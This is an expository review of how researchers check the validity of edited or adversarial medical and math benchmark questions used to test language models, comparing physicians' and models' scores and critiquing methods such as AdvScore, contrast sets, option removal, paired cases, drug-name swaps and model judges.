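The triage edits were not designed to mislead anyone, so they don't test how doctors would fare against an attack. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, writing 100 multiple-choice questions to exploit the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it doesn't fit. One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner and has no brain. Bleeding in the brain is a well-known risk of blood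 thinners, so a test-taker who relies on the usual pattern may choose it, although this patient can't have it. On another question, involving measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, OpenAI's model o1 suggested using the forehead.

Five physicians took the test online and averaged only 66%, even though a separate panel had judged the questions reasonable for a new medical graduate. The best model at the time, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%.

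Some of these mistakes may have nothing to do with the traps. Kim and colleagues wrote new questions rather than editing existing ones, so there are no trap-free versions to compare them with. The physicians might also have scored 66% on equally difficult questions without traps, and Kim and colleagues note that such a score is typical of specialist exams. An experiment with matched pairs, in which some physicians answer the ordinary version and others the trap, would separate the effect of the traps from that of the questions' difficulty.

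At least three of the five physicians answered incorrectly on 20 of the 100 questions. If a question is valid only when most experts answer it correctly, all 20 must be discarded, but many may be sound. DeepSeek-R1 answered nine of the 20 correctly in at least 11 of 15 attempts. According to Kim and colleagues, its explanations for these nine followed conditions stated in the question that most of the physicians had missed. Discarding these nine would therefore remove good tests.

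DeepSeek-R1 was consistently wrong on another eight of the 20. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have produced inconsistent answers. This would be true of ambiguous questions, but if the answer key were wrong, a good model would consistently be marked wrong. Kim and colleagues also inspected these eight by hand and found no systematic flaws, which is better evidence that the keys are correct.

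The count of 20 also depends heavily on which physicians took the test. On 17 of these questions, exactly three of the five physicians were wrong, so one more correct answer would have removed that question from the count.

### Anchoring and authority

Many attacks rely on habits of thought that doctors share, such as anchoring, in which early information has too much influence on the final judgement. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025), a review of research on emergency medicine, gives the example of a clinician who first suspects a heart attack and then discounts signs of a torn aorta. It found three studies that reported anchoring. One interviewed consultants about blood transfusions for injured patients, and another studied how physicians make end-of-life decisions for elderly patients. The third looked at patients who went to an ordinary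 ward and needed intensive care within 48 hours. Among those whose diagnosis had changed, anchoring was the most prominent bias in 2019.

These studies make it plausible that a misleading detail could sway a doctor, but they don't measure how often it would. In interviews and case reviews, reviewers identify a bias after the decision, when they may already know the outcome. To measure the effect of a detail, researchers would have to give similar doctors the same case with and without it.

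An irrelevant anchor can also be hard to tell from weak evidence. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* (2011), a review of statistical thinking in medicine, describes emergency doctors who send a patient home from the low-risk area but would have admitted the same patient from the high-risk area. The review treats the location as irrelevant, but a nurse usually assigns patients to an area after a first assessment, so the location carries some information about how ill they seemed. If the doctors made a mistake, they gave that information too much weight.

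Whether false authority misleads doctors is less clear. In MedMisBench, false claims misled models far more often when they were attributed to an authority than when they were presented as the patient's belief. Doctors have good reasons to trust guidelines, so a convincing fake might mislead them too. The MedMisBench panel's verdicts can't settle this, because its members knew which sentence was false. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) leaves a similar gap. It found that adding a user's belief in a different answer to exam questions systematically changed GPT-4.1-mini's responses, but it tested only the model, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would resist the same suggestion.

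### Scoring a question by the gap between people and models

If both experts and models answer an edited question, the gap between their success rates shows whether the question is especially hard for models. The invented figures below show what might happen with the bladder infection question when researchers score both groups against the original correct answer, nitrofurantoin.

| Edit | Doctors who match the key | Models that match the key | Gap |
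|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister recently took fluconazole | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| A dull backache, with no temperature given | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| She has advanced kidney disease | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The first edit is a valid attack, and it is the only one with a large gap between doctors and models. The other two affect both groups because they make the question unclear or change its answer. But a small gap doesn't prove that an item is invalid, because a well-made trick question might fool doctors and models equally often.

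Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, developed a more formal version called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the skill of test-takers from the same set of answers. The probability that a person or model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

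Here β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is its discriminability, or how strongly success depends on skill. A test-taker whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. For an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi, skill hardly helps, so the estimate of γ is close to zero and everyone's chance is close to 50%.

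The score for a question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ).

The margin μ is the estimated success probability of skilled humans minus that of skilled models. The term δ measures disagreement among the most skilled humans and lowers the score. The term κ raises the score of questions that discriminate well between test-takers. For positive γ, κ simplifies to 1 − e^(−γ).

Suppose the skilled humans have an average skill of 1, the skilled models have an average skill of 0, and the question has a difficulty of 0.5. If γ is 2, the humans have a 73% chance of answering correctly and the models have a 27% chance, a margin of 0.46. With δ at 0.1, the score is about 0.78. If γ is instead 0.1, as for an ambiguous question, the chances are 51% and 49%, and the score is below 0.03.

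The second question scores badly because its margin is tiny, and the disagreement term hardly affects the score. Sung and colleagues calculate that term for crowdworkers from the success probabilities that the formula predicts. When γ is close to zero, the formula predicts nearly the same probability for everyone, so the term nearly vanishes for the ambiguous questions it is meant to penalise.

A more serious limitation is that the formula puts humans and models on a single scale of skill. If the skilled humans have a higher average skill than the skilled models, the formula gives them the better chance on every question with positive γ. It can't represent a question on which models do unusually well or badly for their overall skill, yet an attack is meant to make them do unusually badly. Sung and colleagues report that all the questions in their trivia benchmark, AdvQA, had positive scores.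 A benchmark of ordinary questions would also have positive scores if the humans were better at it overall. A more direct way to evaluate an attack would be to measure how much the gap between experts and models grows from the base item to the edited version.

AdvScore is better suited to comparing whole benchmarks. AdvQA scored 0.31 and an older trivia benchmark, TrickMe, scored 0.13. Two others, Bamboogle and FM2, had negative scores, meaning the models outperformed the humans. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years as models improved. A question can therefore stop being adversarial without any change to its wording or answer, so any claim that an edit fools models but not experts should include a date and a list of models.

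The method also needs many human answers. Sung and colleagues used 9,347 answers across four benchmarks and list their reliance on expert-level annotation as a limitation. Gourabathina and colleagues paid the US physicians in their triage study $200 an hour.

### Which expert?

"The expert" in these comparisons is sometimes an individual and sometimes a group, and their scores can differ widely. Kim and colleagues' physicians averaged 66% individually, but the majority was right on 80 of the 100 questions. Sung and colleagues define skilled humans as those whose estimated skill is above their group's average, with no professional qualification required. Because the answer key determines who counts as skilled, mistakes in the key would also affect who is treated as an expert.

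Time matters as well. Kim and colleagues gave their physicians two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each. The medical students in MedPerturb took about five minutes per text. A doctor who misses a detail in 72 seconds might well notice it in five minutes.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to mislead ten neural networks and showed them to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second. In one session, for example, the viewers had to decide whether each picture showed a cat or a dog. They made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The researchers also added the same patterns upside down, to check that the alterations hadn't just made the pictures harder to see, and this caused fewer mistakes.

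In another test, neither answer was correct. Viewers might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". More than half the time, they chose the answer that the attack favoured. The alterations therefore pushed people towards a particular wrong answer, much as a false claim in MedMisBench pushes a model towards one distractor.

Elsayed and colleagues then asked whether they had fooled their hurried viewers or changed what the pictures showed. They concluded that they had fooled the viewers, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. They thus used the unhurried judgments to decide the correct answers for the hurried viewers.

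The same division would work for medical questions. A careful, unhurried expert with access to guidelines and colleagues should decide whether an edit preserves the answer. Researchers should then test whether the edit would also mislead doctors in practice by giving typical doctors the time and information they would normally have. A busy doctor's mistake doesn't make an attack invalid, but it undermines the claim that only models fall for it.

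An expert with plenty of time can still be wrong. Elsayed and colleagues point out that anyone trying to fool people who have no time limit would need a more reliable source of correct answers than human labels. In medicine, a later test result can sometimes provide the correct answer.

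## How are edits that are meant to change the answer checked?

A test can catch a model that ignores edits only if the edits change the correct answer. Checking these edits is more work for the expert, who has to determine the new answer instead of confirming that the old one still holds.

Suppose a test adds advanced kidney disease to the bladder infection item, which should change the answer from nitrofurantoin to ceftriaxone. An expert has to confirm that ceftriaxone is now the best option and that nitrofurantoin is no longer acceptable. If nitrofurantoin were still acceptable, the test would wrongly penalise a model for keeping its answer. In an ordinary attack, where the answer should stay the same, a faulty edit penalises a model for responding to a detail that matters.

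### Contrast sets

Tests of this kind became common in language research after *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed them as a standard addition to benchmarks. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test question, most of them with a different correct answer. In one of the paper's ten benchmarks, the model must judge whether a sentence about a pair of images is true. In one example, the original sentence correctly says that two chow dogs of similar colour and pose are face to face in one image. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes it false.

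The edits are small because benchmarks contain accidental patterns that a model can exploit. In one benchmark on whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" almost never appears when the answer is yes. A small edit changes the answer but leaves most of these patterns in place, so a model that relies on them gets the new version wrong.

Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. They want the benchmark's creators to write the edits without watching how any model responds, so that the edits don't cluster around one model's weaknesses. This also avoids a problem with MedFuzz, which keeps an edit because it made the model answer wrongly and so tends to collect faulty edits. Gardner and colleagues doubt that software could write the edits, since a program that reliably changes a question's answer would usually have to be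 able to answer the question.

A model passes a contrast set only if it answers every version correctly. If C is the set of edited questions x′ with their correct answers y′, and f(x′) is the model's answer, then

consistency(C) = 1 if f(x′) = y′ for every pair in C, and 0 otherwise.

Models scored up to 25% lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Failing a contrast set reveals a fault in the model, but a model that passes may still fail on edits the set doesn't include.

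For many of the language benchmarks, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 edited questions. Medical questions are harder to edit this way, even when the edit is very simple.

### Removing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and left the vignette and question unchanged. A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and 68 of the 100 questions remained in the test.

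The article doesn't give the reasons for dropping the other 32 questions. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*, a question was kept only if the new option was the sole correct answer, so the clinician presumably thought another option was acceptable in many of the dropped questions. This is a known problem in exam writing. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns against "None of the above" when the options are not absolutely true or false, because the test-taker then has to compare each option with every answer that isn't listed.

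The bladder infection item would have this problem. If "None of the other answers" replaces nitrofurantoin, ceftriaxone is still on the list. Ceftriaxone is an injected drug that doctors prefer to save for more serious illness, but it would probably cure the infection, so a clinician could defend either option.

A second clinician might have kept a very different number of questions, since the two clinicians who reviewed the edits by Xu and colleagues often disagreed. The number of questions may also have changed during the study. All twelve limits of the published confidence intervals are multiples of 1/74, which suggests that an earlier version of the test had 74 questions.

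On the 68 questions, accuracy fell by between 8.8 percentage points (DeepSeek-R1, from 92.6% to 83.8%) and 38.2 points (Llama-3.3-70B, from 80.9% to 42.6%). The article's text and table differ on which drop belongs to which of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but all three drops are between 26.5 and 36.8 points. These models are now old, so the study's method is more useful than its scores.

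Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because they require the same clinical reasoning. But the edit also changes how the model can reach the answer. In the original, a model that is unsure about the case can still pick the most plausible option. In the edited version, it has to be confident enough to reject every remaining option, including some that exam writers made plausible on purpose. Doctors might also find this harder, but none took the test.

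### Pairs of patients

Experts can avoid many of these doubts by writing the original and the changed case together. In *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026), a three-person medical team wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy and child health in the words of a patient or parent, such as one about a ten-day-old baby who refuses to eat. The team changed as few details of each original as they could to reach a different diagnosis, for example by replacing or worsening a symptom, altering a risk factor, shifting the timing or adding another illness.

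In several stages of clinical review, reviewers checked that every case contained enough information for a diagnosis, that the edit changed the diagnosis, and that the edit was as small as possible. These are the right checks for a new answer key, but Adewuyi and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed or how many cases failed, so their rejection rate can't be compared with the 32% in the study by Bedi and colleagues. The models wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list, and another language model graded them.

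The main measure is the "bias trap rate", the share of correctly diagnosed base cases for which the model gets the changed case wrong. The table gives this rate and the share of pairs in which the model diagnoses both cases correctly, in percent. For comparison, the last column gives the square of the model's accuracy on the base cases, which is the share of pairs it would get right if the two cases were equally hard and its results on them were independent.

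| Model | Base case right | Bias trap rate | Both right | Both right if equally hard and unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8 | 50.4 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4 | 35.0 | 47.0 | 52.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4 | 25.6 | 57.6 | 59.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0 | 25.8 | 60.8 | 67.2 |

Adewuyi and colleagues treat the gap between the base score and the paired score as a measure of how far ordinary accuracy overstates a model's robustness. Much of the gap arises because getting two cases right is harder than getting one right. GPT-5.4's score falls by 19.8 points, but it would fall by 17.5 points even if the changed cases were no harder than the base cases and its results on the two were independent. Kimi K2.5's paired score is well below the score expected under these assumptions, so the changed cases seem to be harder for it.

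The bias trap rate counts any wrong answer to the changed case, including a diagnosis that fits neither version. Its name implies a narrower fault, "diagnostic fixation", which Adewuyi and colleagues define as giving the original diagnosis to the changed case.

In their detailed results, GPT-4o, helped by a system that looks up medical reference material, got the changed case wrong in 60 of the 167 pairs where it had the base case right (35.9%) and in 18 of the 50 pairs where it had the base case wrong (36.0%). The error rate was about the same whether or not it got the base case right. Fixation on the old diagnosis could still be present, because general knowledge of a condition should help with both cases and might cancel out its effect. Counting how often the wrong answer was the old diagnosis would test for fixation more directly.

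Paired scoring is more informative when a model could do well by giving the same answer to every question. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched real intensive-care patients who had similar measurements but differed in whether they had a particular diagnosis, then asked models whether each patient had it. A model that always answers no gets half of the questions right but no complete pairs, while one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4o answered correctly for 68% of patients and 37% of pairs. Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly for 58% of patients but only 20% of pairs, which is worse than random guessing.

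With real patients, nobody has to work out how an edit changes the diagnosis, but the answer key may still be wrong. It comes from the diagnosis codes for the whole intensive-care stay, while the models are given measurements from only the first 24 hours, so the decisive finding may have come later. Yu and colleagues therefore had experts make their own diagnoses for a sample of cases, using only the measurements in the benchmark.

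### Six edits and a 94% failure rate

Pan and colleagues found a 94% failure rate for the median model, using a mix of answer-preserving and answer-changing edits to MedQA questions. They describe all six edits as designed to change the correct answer, but three leave it unchanged. The last column gives the share of edited questions that physicians judged valid.

| Edit | What it does | Answer key | Judged valid |
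|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | Replaces the correct option with "None of the options are correct" | Replaced | No count; described as effectively 100% |
| Question inversion | Asks, for example, which diagnosis is not the most likely | Replaced by all the other options | 96% |
| Physiological impossibility | Makes one measurement impossible and adds an option saying that the text contains false information | Replaced by the added option | 97% |
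| Choice expansion | Adds distractors until there are eight or nine options | Kept | 86% |
| Narrative distraction | Adds an irrelevant remark, such as that a cousin's favourite number is 13 | Kept | No count; described as effectively 100% |
| Cognitive bait | Adds claims favouring a wrong option, such as that most colleagues would choose it | Kept | No figure for MedQA |

Two board-certified physicians each judged samples of 100 edited questions for inversion, impossibility and choice expansion. The automated judges in the study scored other tests, such as whether a model leaks private information. On MedQA, software only has to compare the letters a model chooses with the new answer key.

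These checks have gaps. The physicians' figures cover only single edits, but later rounds of an attack often combine edits. The model that writes a combined edit also checks its validity, although its task is to make the target fail. Pan and colleagues also don't say how often the two physicians agreed, or whether the samples came from successful attacks, which are the ones counted in the 94%.

It is hard to accept that answer negation is effectively always valid. Bedi and colleagues made almost the same edit to questions from the same benchmark, and their clinician kept only 68 of 100. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a man has itchy, watery eyes in spring, and the edit removes the correct treatment, ketotifen eye drops. The remaining options include fluorometholone, a steroid eye drop that doctors sometimes use for severe eye allergies. It is a poor first choice for mild symptoms,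 but it isn't as clearly wrong as the glaucoma drug that is also on the list. The wording "None of the options are correct" is also awkward, because if that option is correct, then one of the options is correct. Bedi and colleagues avoided this by including the word "other".

Narrative distraction is much less likely to change the correct answer by accident, because it adds details that can't affect a diagnosis, such as a cousin's favourite number. But a valid edit doesn't fix a faulty original question. One published example asks what else a woman is likely to have, given a photograph of her nails. The models received only the text, so GPT-4o's correct answer before the edit may have been a guess that almost any edit could change.

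The evidence on cognitive bait is also confusing because Pan and colleagues call it highly effective on MedQA in their results but call such attacks ineffective there in their discussion.

### When more than one option can be correct

Pan and colleagues told the models that several options could be correct, so an added distractor can be a second correct answer.

One published question asks which mechanism best explains why contraceptive pills failed in a woman who became pregnant while also taking rifampin, a tuberculosis drug. The answer key is that rifampin increases the activity of CYP3A4, a liver enzyme that breaks down the hormones in the pill. Choice expansion added four options, including one saying that rifampin makes the liver clear ethinylestradiol, one of those hormones, faster through glucuronidation, another way of processing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose both this option and the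 original answer, and the test marked it wrong.

The added option is at least partly plausible. *Ethynilestradiol 20 mcg plus Levonorgestrel 100 mcg*, a review of a contraceptive pill, confirms that the body processes ethinylestradiol by glucuronidation. *Rifampin modulation of xeno‐ and endobiotic conjugating enzyme mRNA expression* explains that rifampin activates a receptor that regulates the genes for the enzymes involved. CYP3A4 is still the best explanation, so an expert asked for one answer would choose it, but one told that several answers could be correct might reasonably choose both.

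The 86% validity rate for choice expansion therefore depends on the physicians' instructions, which Pan and colleagues don't report. If the physicians judged whether the original answer was still the best, they may have passed questions with a second defensible answer.

The instruction alone also makes questions harder. It lowered the median MedQA score from 86% to 80%, and reduced the scores of Llama-4-Scout, MedGemma and Gemma-3 by more than 35%. Pan and colleagues say they attacked each model only on questions it had answered correctly in unmodified form. If so, the new instruction alone could explain over a third of the failures for those three models.

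### What inverted questions measure

In all four published failures that involve inversion, the model did not repeat the original answer. It chose only options that were correct under the new key, and failed because it left some out. Pan and colleagues take the failures on inverted questions as a sign that models match surface patterns, but a model that overlooked the word "not" would give the original answer again.

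In one of these questions, a man has a swollen right ureter, the tube that drains the kidney, and the edited question asks which causes are not the most likely. The new answer key includes four of the five options, and DeepSeek-R1 chose three of them. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a single answer to a question about which changes "would not occur" when a patient stands up. Exam questions with "not" usually have one exception as their answer, so it is natural to read this question the same way, although the instructions allowed several answers. Four examples can't show what caused most of the failures, but they don't support the claim that models ignored the negation.

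Requiring a complete list also makes a question much harder. If a model judges each of five options correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A model that can usually pick out the single best answer might therefore fail many inverted questions even though it interprets the wording correctly.

Impossible measurements raise a similar problem. One edit changes a patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from 4.2 to 420 mg/dL. A doctor might notice that 420 would be unremarkable for kidney failure in µmol/L, the unit many countries use, and assume the unit was wrong. The diagnosis would stay the same. The answer key changes only because of a note instructing the model to choose the new option if the text contains impossible information. A model that makes the diagnosis anyway has failed to follow that note, which is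 a real mistake but not a gap in its medical knowledge.

### Separating difficulty, format and misreading

A model may score lower after an answer-changing edit because the new question is harder, because its format is unfamiliar, or because the model missed the change. The edit is meant to reveal only the last of these causes.

In choice expansion, the causes overlap. Going from five options to nine lowers the chance of a lucky guess from 20% to 11% and gives the model more plausible wrong answers to choose from. *Item format statistics and readability of extended matching questions*, a study of medical students' exams, notes that questions generally get harder with more options, though its own eight-option questions were only slightly harder than the rest. The models also had to reply with letters alone, so they couldn't say that a second option was partly right.

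Researchers could separate these causes by testing a few extra versions of each question. To measure the effect of an unfamiliar option, they could replace a distractor with "None of the other answers". The correct option is still on the list, so a model that does badly on this version is struggling with the format. For an inverted question, they could ask about each option separately and check whether the model's judgments are right even when its combined list is incomplete. They could also look at the wrong answers themselves. If the model repeats the old answer, that suggests it missed the edit. A partial list suggests a problem with the format.

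Without such comparisons, a high failure rate is also hard to relate to medical practice. Pan and colleagues rate answer negation, question inversion and choice expansion as having low clinical plausibility, and present them as tests of a model's underlying abilities. They repeated the attacks three times on three models and got similar failure rates, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a question with a wrong answer key or a confusing format would also produce the same failure each time. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Bedi and colleagues had doctors answer the edited questions under the same instructions, which would show how much of the drop in accuracy is specific to models.

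## Can a calculation, a rule or another model replace expert review?

Expert review is slow and expensive, so researchers often leave most of the checking to software. In mathematics, a calculation can replace nearly all the expert's work. In medicine, no cheaper check has yet replaced the expert, because each tests something narrower than whether the original answer is still the best.

| Check | What a pass certifies | An answer-changing edit that can still pass |
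|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | The two texts cover much the same ground | Changing "fever" to "no fever" |
| Fixed rule | The edit is of a permitted kind | Swapping one drug name for another that happens to be a second correct answer |
| Calculation | The answer follows from the formula | A new remark that makes the formula wrong |
| Model judge | Another model saw no problem | A detail whose importance that model doesn't know |

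### Why "reports fever" and "does not report fever" score as close

The program that checks similarity in attacks such as TextFooler converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and compares the directions in which the two lists point. For embeddings a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position in a and b, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction.

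Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough to show the problem. Suppose the first two describe the topic, and the third is positive if the patient has the symptom and negative if not. "Reports fever" might be (3, 4, 1) and "does not report fever" (3, 4, −1), which gives a cosine similarity of 24/26, or 0.92. A harmless rewording that shifts the emphasis might be (4, 2, 1), and its similarity to the original is only 0.90. The negation scores higher because it changes only the third number, which matters most to a doctor but contributes little to the similarity.

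Real embedding models behave in much the same way. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour" using three embedding models, which gave similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tested two edits to a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating the sentence gave 0.98, so no threshold can accept the first edit and reject the second. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models fail a simple test in which a paraphrase should score well above a negation.

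Researchers still cite high similarity scores as evidence that their edits preserve meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which measured how typos, formatting and rewording affect models, cites an average similarity of 0.962 between original and edited questions. Scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable, but one of the models above gave a pair of opposite findings about a tumour almost the same score.

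### Rules and drug names

The safest rule is to shuffle the answer options. Their content stays the same, so a program only has to record the correct answer's new letter. The exceptions are options that refer to other options by letter or position, such as "both A and C".

Replacing a drug's generic name with a brand name looks almost as safe. In the bladder infection item, nitrofurantoin would become Macrobid. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, tried this on MedQA and on MedMCQA, a benchmark of Indian medical exam questions, and named the resulting test RABBITS. They took the names from RxNorm, a US database of drug names, and removed brands that are also ordinary words, such as "today". Software then made the replacements, and two physicians read the results. The most common problems were these:

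- The software confused combination drugs with single ones. It turned trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole into "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", for example.
- Some brands were veterinary products.
- Some brands were the wrong form of the drug, such as a skin cream in a vignette where the patient receives the drug into a vein.
- Some names also refer to substances in the body or in food, such as insulin, calcium and caffeine.

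A better list of names can fix the first two problems, but the other two depend on the question, because "insulin" can be a drug in one sentence and a hormone in another. Gallifant and colleagues therefore cleaned the list, repeated the replacements, and had the physicians do a second review to remove any questions that were still ambiguous or inconsistent. The final test has 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

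Accuracy fell by an average of 4% after the swap, although the larger models could match more than 97% of the brand names to their generic names when asked directly. Gallifant and colleagues suspect that models had memorised benchmark questions, which mostly use generic names. But generic names also contain information that brand names lack. Endings such as "-pril" and "-olol" indicate a drug's class, as Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) explains. *What's in a Name?* (2026) found that models use such endings as clues even when the drug is invented, as with "tablecillin".

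Replacing a generic drug name with a brand name removes the clue in the generic name's ending. The answer key stays correct, but the question may become harder for doctors too, since they learn the same endings. Gallifant and colleagues don't report doctors' scores on the two versions, so the drop in model accuracy shows that models are sensitive to drug names, but not that they are more sensitive than doctors.

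### When a rule adds a second correct answer

Rules that replace a distractor are riskier, because the new option has to be wrong. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced a drug or disease name in a distractor with another name of the same type. Their rule excludes the key but doesn't check that the new option is wrong.

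In their first example, a woman develops a severe headache and vomiting after a wine tasting. She takes phenelzine, an antidepressant that can cause dangerously high blood pressure when combined with some foods and drinks. The question asks what is most likely to be elevated, and the intended answer is blood pressure. The attack replaced one distractor, a muscle enzyme, with parathyroid hormone, and the model then answered incorrectly. But the woman also has a significant vitamin D deficiency, which raises parathyroid hormone. Blood pressure is still the better answer, since it explains her symptoms and she takes a vitamin D supplement, but parathyroid hormone is much easier to defend than the muscle enzyme.

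Another edit is clearly valid. In a question about chest pain on exertion, the attack changed one of the wrong options by replacing metoprolol, a heart drug, with an amino sugar. The model then switched from the correct option to a wrong one that the attack had not changed.

Xian and colleagues could also choose replacements by embedding similarity to the correct answer. With one attempt per question, random disease names misled the model Flan-UL2 on 15.7% of the MedMCQA disease questions it had answered correctly, and names chosen to be close to the correct answer misled it on 25.5%. Close names are harder to tell apart from the correct answer, but they are also more likely to be correct themselves, so some of the extra successes may be invalid.

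Rules can also remove information that a question needs. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) replaced medical terms with everyday ones from a published vocabulary to imitate how patients write. They assume in their definition of an edit that the correct answer stays the same, and they report no expert check of this. In a MedQA question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, the rule reworded "prothrombin time" and "platelets", and two of the four models switched to a wrong answer.

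Zhao and Yang explain that rewording the names of tests can break the link between a question and its options. Prothrombin time is one of two standard clotting tests, and in patients with lupus and clots the other test is often the abnormal one. If the everyday wording could mean either test, the question no longer has a single best answer. A few such items could matter a great deal, because the rewording lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.4 percentage points, or about four of the 300 questions each model answered.

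### Recalculating the answer

A program can work out the new answer to an edited arithmetic problem. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school problems into templates with variables for the names and numbers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. If F and S are the numbers for Friday and Saturday, the answer is F + S + 2F, which gives 190. A program can insert new numbers and use the same formula to compute the new answer.

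Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked the templates. They used software to confirm that each template gave the recorded answer with the original numbers and that the new numbers met conditions such as dividing evenly. People read ten samples per template. After testing the models, the researchers re-read any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly, because a wrong answer key would make good models appear to fail.

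A formula can't show whether it still matches the wording of a question, which matters when an edit adds a remark. In the kiwi problem, the edit adds that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

Could a careful reader do the same? The remark begins with "but", and school problems rarely include a number that isn't needed, so a reader has some reason to look for a use for it. But a small kiwi is still a kiwi, and nothing suggests that Oliver threw any away. The answer is still 190, and subtracting five is a mistake. Slightly different remarks would have different effects:

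| Remark about five of Sunday's kiwis | How many kiwis does Oliver have? |
|---|---|
| They were a bit smaller than average | 190 |
| They were too small to sell | 190, but 185 if the question asked how many he can sell |
| They were badly bruised | Probably 190, though he may have thrown them away |
| He ate them on the way home | 185 |

The original formula gives 190 in every row, so someone has to read the remark to know whether the formula still applies. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't say whether they repeated their manual checks after adding the remarks. Anyone can decide whether a small kiwi counts, but deciding whether a sibling's alpha-thalassaemia matters takes medical training.

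The irrelevant remarks caused large drops in accuracy in 2024, including a drop of more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. Some newer models handle irrelevant text much better. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added irrelevant sentences to the original versions of the same 100 problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% on the originals and 94.7% on the edited versions, weighted towards the largest edits. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. The added sentences differ from those in GSM-Symbolic, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

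Other successors change the mathematics itself. Golsefid mentions MATH-Perturb, a 2025 test that makes both simple and hard changes to competition problems. If a change requires a different method, the old formula no longer works, so someone has to solve the new problem.

Few medical questions can be answered with a formula. A program could recompute a drug dose for a new body weight, but choosing between two diagnoses would require the likelihood of every finding under each diagnosis. The sickle cell calculation had to use assumed likelihoods for illustration.

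### Letting a model judge the edits

Golsefid's August 2026 study relies on models to decide which edits are valid. One model writes candidate edits, and each candidate then goes through a series of checks, or "gates", which vary with the kind of edit. For an added irrelevant sentence, there are three:

1. A structural check confirms that the numbers needed for the answer are still there.
2. A model checks that the new text entails the original, meaning that everything in the original is still true.
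3. A model judge decides whether the added text is irrelevant.

Of 5,673 candidates across all kinds of edit, 4,473 (78.9%) passed. The first two checks are good at catching deletions and contradictions but weak at catching additions. Adding "He ate five of them on the way home" leaves the original numbers in place, and it is still true that Oliver picked all the kiwis. Similarly, a vignette that adds "She has advanced kidney disease" still entails everything in the original bladder infection item. Only the third check could reject these edits, so its accuracy matters most. Golsefid didn't measure that accuracy, and recommends comparing a sample of the verdicts with human judgments.

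Romanou and colleagues compared a model's judgments with those of experts. They used GPT-5 to check whether typos, split words, merged words or deleted common words had removed anything needed to reach the original answer. It flagged only 5 of 2,400 edited questions (0.2%). Three expert annotators judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgments matched theirs on 94.0% of that sample.

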